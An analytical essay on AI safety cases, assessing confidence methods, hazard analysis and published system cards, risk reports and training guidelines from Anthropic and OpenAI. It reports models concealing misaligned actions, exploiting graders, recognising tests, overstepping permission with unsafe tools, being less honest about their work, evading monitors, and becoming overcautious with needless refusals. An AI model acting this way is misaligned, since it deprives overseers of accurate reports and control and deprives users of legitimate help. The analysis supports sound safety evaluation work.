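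Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the sum of doubts or the simple product for general use, because both give very low confidence for large arguments whatever their structure. But averaging confidence across subclaims is easy to misuse. It works if exactly one of several situations will occur and each subclaim covers one of them. A claim that a model can't help with cyberattacks, biological weapons or sabotage is true only if all three parts are. With 90% confidence in each part, the average is 90%, but if the doubts are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 73%.

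### Are the numbers false precision?

The same three inputs can give anything from 55% to 99.7%, which is a reason to question whether the calculation is worth doing. Graydon and Holloway studied 12 methods for calculating confidence and showed, by changing the inventors' own examples, that all of them can give implausible results. In one case, confidence that a list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, but confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

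Bloomfield and Rushby's newer method gives 89.9% and 0.009% for the same case, which is much more plausible. They also argue that the second version would have failed their logical checks before anyone calculated a probability. But Graydon and Holloway had also criticised inventors of such methods for illustrating them with examples instead of testing them with experiments or historical records. Handling a known counterexample well doesn't show that a method can distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones.

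Of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and one had a positive view, by Barrett and colleagues' count. One barrier in the study is "confidence in confidence", the problem of deciding how far to trust a confidence figure. For example, an analyst has no obvious rule for when to stop looking for defeaters.

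Describing confidence in words can also mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which Bloomfield and Rushby say contributed to the failure. They contrast this with the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates even though engineers had serious concerns about how the seals would behave in cold weather. They recommend using the numbers mainly to compare arguments and find weak points. Their 2024 paper adds that a developer who needs a definite probability should put it in the claim and argue for it there.

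The seven-component result holds despite this objection because it shows how accurate the inputs would have to be, without assuming that they are accurate. A developer who can't defend 99.3% for each component has no basis for claiming 95% for the whole argument.

### Borrowing the name without the hazard analysis

None of these calculations covers a hazard missing from the argument. In older industries, engineers look for hazards from the first design onwards and keep revising the list until the system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues object that alignment researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without most of this work. Alignment researchers justify safety cases by their use in aviation and nuclear power, but this justification fails if they leave out the methods that made safety cases useful there.

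Two of their examples are decisions developers make long before release. A developer might change the training data or methods to limit what the model learns about weapons, or consider the risks of a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

Evidence from a model's development would help with flaws that several evaluations share, such as poor elicitation. If a developer can show that it removed nearly all the relevant weapons research from the training data, that is a reason to expect low ability, and it doesn't depend on how well the testers elicited the model. The developer would still need to show that the model couldn't work out the missing knowledge or look it up.

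Some of the difference is deliberate. Clymer and colleagues limited their framework to deployment decisions and said that developers could adapt it to training. General-purpose models also make hazard analysis harder, because the developer doesn't know all the ways people will use them. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, but still consider hazard analysis one of the most important and failure-prone parts of safety engineering. They suggest analysing a range of representative uses in detail. This would help the developer judge how incomplete the list of hazards is, though it wouldn't make the list complete.

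Barrett and colleagues encountered a version of this problem with novel cyberattacks. Since nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, their template relies on monitoring after release. Any doubt about the monitoring needs its own risk assessment, which requires estimating the harm from those same unknown attacks. They suggest emphasizing resilience more, meaning the ability to limit damage and recover regardless of the type of attack.

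### Confirmation bias

Haddon-Cave's warning about authors who set out to prove that a system is safe also applies to AI developers. According to Feakins and colleagues, the alignment researcher Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for their bad "epistemic effects" and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues partly agree, but reply that a proper safety case should bring together evidence about risks throughout development.

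Barrett and colleagues accept that the writers of a safety case will be biased, and propose that other people try to prove them wrong, as in a court with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The writing team first attacks its own argument, for example by imagining that the safety case has failed and asking why. Colleagues who didn't work on it then do the same, followed by outside reviewers. Barrett and colleagues cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One participant attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend counter-cases, which argue in full for the opposite conclusion.

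Opposite biases cancel only if both sides have similar resources. An outside reviewer with two weeks and a public version of the model can't challenge a team that has had months with the internal version. A court also has a judge who works for neither side, whereas an AI developer usually makes the release decision itself. Outside reviewers would be a stronger check if they could run their own tests, publish the defeaters they consider unresolved and report to someone other than the team that wants to release the model.

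## What published AI safety documents include and omit

People outside an AI company usually see only the documents it publishes. To judge whether a score supports a release, they need to know how the company got from the score to its conclusion.

*When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) gives an example of a published rating that leaves out important detail. OpenAI tested how well GPT-4o could persuade people, using thresholds it had registered in advance. The voice version was rated low risk, and the text version "marginally" crossed from low to medium. The scorecard gave the model a single label, "Medium". Taking the worse of the two results was cautious, but a reader who saw only the label wouldn't know that one version was below the threshold for medium risk and the other barely above it.

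### Six questions for three documents

The table compares three documents from 2026: Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, and AISI's evaluations on The Last Ones, its simulated company network.

| Question | Anthropic's card | OpenAI's framework | AISI's evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the limit stated? | In words, such as replacing an entry-level researcher | Harm in numbers (over 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident), capability in words | No, AISI only measures ability |
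| Was the pass mark fixed beforehand? | For some tests, but not for the staff survey | Required, but the risk tiers contain no scores | Success means completing all 32 steps |
| Are there trial counts? | Yes for some, such as 20 biologists and 16 staff | It contains no test results | Usually ten runs per model |
| Is there an allowance for systematic error? | Retested one task with experimental tools | Safety margins of no stated size | Names biases in both directions, such as missing defenders and a token limit |
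| Is the result tied to a release condition? | Thresholds determine the safeguards | No deployment if the remaining risk is too high | No |
| What would reverse the conclusion? | Two conditions for the creative biology trial, none for the staff survey | The company must record when its reasons would no longer hold | There is no release decision to reverse |

OpenAI's commitment on pass marks is stronger than Anthropic's, but outsiders can't check it. OpenAI says it fixes the relevant performance levels before testing. Unless it shares those levels with someone outside the company beforehand, only insiders can tell whether they changed after the results came in. A company worried that publishing the marks would help attackers could give them to a regulator before testing and publish them later.

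Samadi reports that Anthropic admits in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it can't yet specify which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic promises to make a strong argument for safety instead. Leaving the evaluations open is reasonable in a policy meant to last through several generations of models, but a company that writes its argument after seeing the scores can fit the argument to them. It could keep the policy general and still choose the tests and cutoff scores for each model just before running the tests.

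When a document reports trial counts, readers can work out some of the uncertainty themselves. For example, 6 successes in 10 runs gives a 95% interval of 26% to 88%. For an average, readers also need the standard deviation. In Anthropic's virus trial, participants who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, and the original mark was 4.5. If ten people had taken part and their scores had a standard deviation of 3, the 95% interval for the average would run from about 4.5 to 8.7, just reaching the mark. With a standard deviation of 1.5, it would run from about 5.5 to 7.7, entirely above the mark.

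To account for systematic error, OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound and promises "appropriate safety margins", but it doesn't say how large those margins are.

The last question in the table is the easiest to answer usefully. OpenAI commits to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold. The hypothetical model that solved 24 of 200 simulated break-ins had an upper 95% bound of 15.8%, against a limit of 20%. If better tools multiplied its success rate by more than about 1.27 (20 ÷ 15.8), the bound would exceed the limit, so this would be one condition to record. If the company published that figure, outsiders could retest the model when a new tool appeared and check whether the safety case still held.

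### What the law adds

OpenAI's framework serves as both the framework required by California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's code of practice. Its commitments on safety margins and on conditions that would invalidate the justification are therefore part of how OpenAI says it meets its legal obligations. The framework gives no confidence level for either commitment.

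The code calls for measurable risk tiers, and OpenAI describes its tiers for cyber attacks as measurable. But a model can reach the top tier by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Two evaluators could run the same tests and disagree about how many systems count as "many" or which ones count as hardened.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies mainly to models that the company has released, and covers internal use only in some cases. A model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

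### Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low"

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report covering February to July. In it, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend.

The risk had already increased once without the rating changing. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk from the models then deployed "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic also rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low", but said it was higher than for earlier models. Anthropic had seen that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and earlier versions of it had in rare cases actively concealed what they were doing. Without a number, readers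 can't tell whether the increase in April was smaller or larger than the one in August. The reports also define the risk somewhat differently, so the ratings may not be on quite the same scale.

Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for the August change, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An incident can affect a rating by showing that models misbehave more often than the company thought, which raises the estimated risk. It may also show that tests and safeguards missed something they should have caught, which makes the estimate less trustworthy.

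These two effects can lead to the same overall risk. Suppose a company argues that the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, and has 1% doubt about the argument. If the argument is wrong, the chance is 10%. Then

overall risk = 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 0.2%

| What changes | Claimed risk | Doubt about the argument | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| The company trusts its argument less | 0.1% | 5% | 0.6% |
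| The company finds the model more dangerous | 0.5% | 1% | 0.6% |

The risk triples in both of the last two rows, and a company might report either increase as a move from "very low" to "low". But the company would need better tests in the second row, and a better-behaved model or stronger safeguards in the third. A reader who sees only the new rating can't tell which of these the company needs.

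Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated AI research at "low" but was noticeably less confident in that rating, because the best tests based on set tasks had become saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could avoid this ambiguity by giving two ratings, one for the size of the risk and one for its confidence in that estimate.

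The report also revised an earlier conclusion about chemical and biological weapons. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic found an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that detects dangerous requests, and retroactively raised its risk rating for known types of these weapons. No capability test could have revealed the gap, because the fault was in a safeguard.

The gap at Anthropic went unnoticed for eleven months. In Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues' hypothetical safety case for misuse, the risk exceeded the threshold only three months after all the safeguards failed. Anthropic's gap may have been much less serious, since its other protections could have kept working. A developer could find such gaps sooner by sending the live system test requests that the classifier should block. Weekly tests would reveal a complete failure within about a week.

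In his review *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found some of the disclosures alarming but considered the report moderately good news overall, because Anthropic didn't have to reveal so much. Comparing companies by the number of problems they admit can be misleading, since a company that never looked for a gap in its classifiers would have none to report.

Axios also reports that Anthropic has an internal model, "Model 2", that appears to be more powerful than Mythos, and that Anthropic does not plan to release it. Keeping a model internal prevents the public from misusing it but does much less to reduce the risk from misalignment, because the company's own staff may give the model access to code and computers.

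### Construct validity in the Claude Opus 4.8 card

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, rated the misalignment risk as very low, though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. An outside critic objected that several of the card's conclusions were more confident than the tests behind them justified. The critic accepted that the card was unusually thorough and did not claim that the model was unsafe.

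One concern was that Anthropic relied on reading Opus 4.8's written reasoning. During reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for successful work, Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated about how to satisfy its grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. Anthropic found this in the written reasoning in about 0.1% of training episodes. Anthropic also examined a sample of episodes with a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words. It found signs that the model was thinking about a grader in about 5% of them and trying to exploit the grader in about 0.5%.

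If both measurements are right, the written reasoning shows only about a fifth of the exploitation. But the tool may be wrong. False alarms in one episode in 200 would be enough to produce the 0.5%. The tool could also have missed cases, because Anthropic examined only part of each episode. To find out which error is larger, testers would have to try the tool on episodes where they already know whether the model was exploiting the grader.

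Anthropic had partly anticipated this concern, writing in the card that written reasoning alone may not be enough to monitor whether models are thinking about graders. It also found that Opus 4.8 was bad at following instructions about what to include in its reasoning or leave out, and took this as a sign that the model couldn't easily hide its intentions there. The critic replied that this protects only against deliberate hiding, and that a thought the model didn't write down would go unnoticed even if the model wasn't trying to hide it.

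Another concern was that the model could recognise tests. When AISI asked it directly, Opus 4.8 distinguished evaluations from real use 79% of the time, up from 68% for Opus 4.7. In a sabotage evaluation, it raised the possibility of a test unprompted in 26.3% of runs, compared with 21.7% for Opus 4.7. In a second evaluation, the rate fell from 3.4% to 1.2%.

To see whether the model behaved differently when it recognised a test, Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with that recognition. The model then became moderately more willing to help with misuse, to deceive without being prompted and to leave out important information. Anthropic interpreted this to mean that recognising a test may make the model slightly more honest and thorough.

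The control experiment makes this hard to interpret. Anthropic also suppressed patterns that should have had no meaning, and one of these reduced the model's remarks about being tested roughly as much as the real ones did. The changes in behaviour might therefore come from any disturbance to the model, regardless of which patterns are suppressed. The critic pointed out that neither explanation is reassuring, because either some of the model's honesty depends on being tested or the experiment can't measure whether it does.

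The critic also objected to the choice of judges. Opus 4.7 summarised its successor's training records and scored how well that successor followed Anthropic's written principles. Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 played the investigator in about 2,600 automated test conversations. Models from one company share much of their training, so they may miss the same problems. Anthropic checked whether the judge gave higher marks to work labelled as Claude's and concluded that favouritism had little effect on the scores. That check can't detect mistakes the judge makes regardless of the label.

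AISI and the company Andon Labs ran their own tests, which reduces this concern, though they used fewer scenarios. Anthropic could reduce it further by having people review a random sample of the conversations the AI judges passed. If reviewers checked 100 and found no problems, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of passed conversations with missed problems would be about 3%. That would be nearly 80 conversations if the judges had passed almost all 2,600.

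### Safeguards and comparisons in the same card

The critic found a similar weakness in some of the card's evidence about safeguards. On one cyber test, Opus 4.8 scored 78.8% without safety filters and 1.0% with them. The lower score shows that the filters work against the test's requests, but attackers will change their requests until something gets through. Google DeepMind reached the same conclusion about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a model reads. According to Samadi, it found that a defence can look strong when testers reuse old attacks and much weaker when they design attacks against that defence.

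Anthropic's test of prompt injection shows the effect of repeated attempts. When Opus 4.8 operated a computer with its safeguards on, attackers who could try 200 times succeeded in 57% of cases, compared with 14.3% for Opus 4.7. If the attempts were independent, these figures would correspond to success rates of about 0.4% and 0.08% per attempt, so a system card that reported only single-attempt rates would make both models look safe.

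Anthropic did not write a new Risk Report for Opus 4.8, saying the model was no more advanced than Mythos Preview. Yet Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two tests related to chemical and biological weapons, results that Anthropic discounted. The company had also rewritten its threshold for such weapons. It had been whether a model could help people obtain and use them. It is now whether a model can replace the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists. Anthropic described the change as a clarification, but a critic said it raised the bar.

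The critic is right that a model below the new threshold may still be above the old one. But Anthropic had a reason to change the old wording, because it had earlier acknowledged that the wording, read literally, already covered many models. A company that revises a threshold could judge one more model under both the old and new wordings and publish both conclusions, so that readers can see how much of a reassuring result came from the revision.

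### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Feakins and colleagues criticized AI safety cases for usually beginning only when the model is finished. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI says it wants to start earlier by requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

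The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and leave out the later use of the model inside or outside the company. They call for several kinds of evidence, described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*:

- **Training tasks:** People and AI agents review the tasks for flaws that a model could exploit, and graders penalise models that try.
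- **Behaviour:** Testers run alignment evaluations and worst-case stress tests, and track how often the model recognises or games a test.
- **Containment:** Partly trained versions of the model attack their own sandbox, the isolated system that holds them, so that staff can find and close gaps.
- **Monitoring:** A live monitor looks for misaligned actions, alerts someone on call and automatically pauses the run. Staff store records of what the agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
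- **Approval:** Staff record their objections, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist sign off.

The guidelines mention "blocking thresholds" for how often a model recognises a test, presumably levels at which a run must stop. The Indian Express gives no figures for them. OpenAI also wants the monitor to have high recall, meaning it catches a large share of the misaligned actions, but a safety case would need a figure for that share.

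Testers can measure a monitor's recall on incidents they already know about. In October, OpenAI described testing its monitors against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable the monitors, according to Business Standard. If a monitor caught all of 59 randomly chosen incidents, OpenAI could be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of incidents of that kind. That estimate might not apply to new ways of evading the monitor.

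A monitor with high recall also tends to raise false alarms, and here each one could stop an expensive training run. If agents take a million actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000, it will raise 100 false alarms a day. Staff would then be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive. Setting a numerical requirement for recall before the run would make it harder to do that quietly.

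Mowshowitz calls the guidelines a good aspirational list that would be far ahead of current practice. He doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He would also like runs to require approval from the board and technical staff. He would count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even when safeguards stop it. This would give OpenAI more data, since a working sandbox prevents most of the harm that would otherwise reveal a problem.

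By 18 November, OpenAI had turned part of this into firm rules for its own work. It wrote that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and continually has its strongest models try to break out of containment. It relies most on containment and monitoring during training, when it knows least about how a model will behave. Alignment and controls on the finished system matter more once people start using the model. At each stage, OpenAI makes a qualitative judgment about whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access.

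OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that such a standard can still stop a release. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra. She said it was less honest with users about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Comparing a model with the previous one is a workable test for decline, but it doesn't show that the previous model was safe enough.

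### What alignment scores can predict

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives a reason to trust comparisons between models' test scores more than the scores themselves. OpenAI studied models with high rates of metagaming, roughly the habit of reasoning about the test as well as the task. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, which surprised OpenAI because a model might be expected to behave better when it knows it is being tested. But models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use.

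Suppose model A ignores warnings in 6% of test cases and 2% of real ones, while model B ignores them in 4% and 1%. The test correctly ranks B as better. But if the limit for real use is 3%, applying it to the test results would wrongly fail both models. A developer could correct for this if the ratio of the test rate to the real rate were stable, but here it is 3 for A and 4 for B.

The Opus 4.8 experiment suggested the opposite bias, with the model behaving slightly better when it recognised a test. A developer therefore can't assume that test awareness always makes a model look safer than it is, and needs to compare test results with real use for each kind of behaviour. This comparison is possible for ignored warnings, which are common enough to count, but not for disasters that have never happened.

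### Anthropic's advice on designing evaluations

Business Standard describes the recommendations Anthropic published on 13 November for designing safety evaluations. Anthropic's recent system cards already follow several of them, though unevenly.

| Recommendation | Anthropic's own practice |
|---|---|
| Start with a clearly defined question | In the Opus 4.6 survey, some staff had a different threshold in mind from the one Anthropic meant |
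| Separate tests that observe behaviour from tests of what causes it | The Opus 4.8 card includes both, with a control experiment for the second |
| Test whole conversations | The Opus 4.8 card reports single requests and simulated conversations |
| Measure needless refusals as well as harmful answers | On a bias test, Anthropic reported that correct answers to answerable questions fell from 88% to 72% over three versions, because the model was too cautious |
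| Beware of bias in AI judges | Opus 4.7 judged Opus 4.8, with a check for favouritism |

Anthropic now recommends failing a model if it gives an inappropriate response at any point in a conversation, and this advice could change scores the most. Opus 4.8 avoided helping with 97.98% of single harmful requests made through Anthropic's developer interface. If each of 20 turns carried the same independent 2.02% risk, the model would fail about 34% of conversations. Real turns aren't independent, because a user can build on earlier answers and a model that has refused once may be more likely to refuse again, so finding the true rate requires testing whole conversations. A pass mark set for single requests would not work for conversations of this length.

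Anthropic warns that AI judges may overlook harmful information, prefer longer answers or favour models from their own company. A judge might pass a dangerous answer because it includes a warning. In August, Anthropic introduced a benchmark that compares AI judgements of safety research proposals with those of experienced researchers. The tested model's judgements matched the researchers' 60% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the researchers agree with each other. The model would be nearly as consistent with them as they are with one another if two researchers agreed only 65% of the time, but a poor substitute if they agreed 95% of the time.
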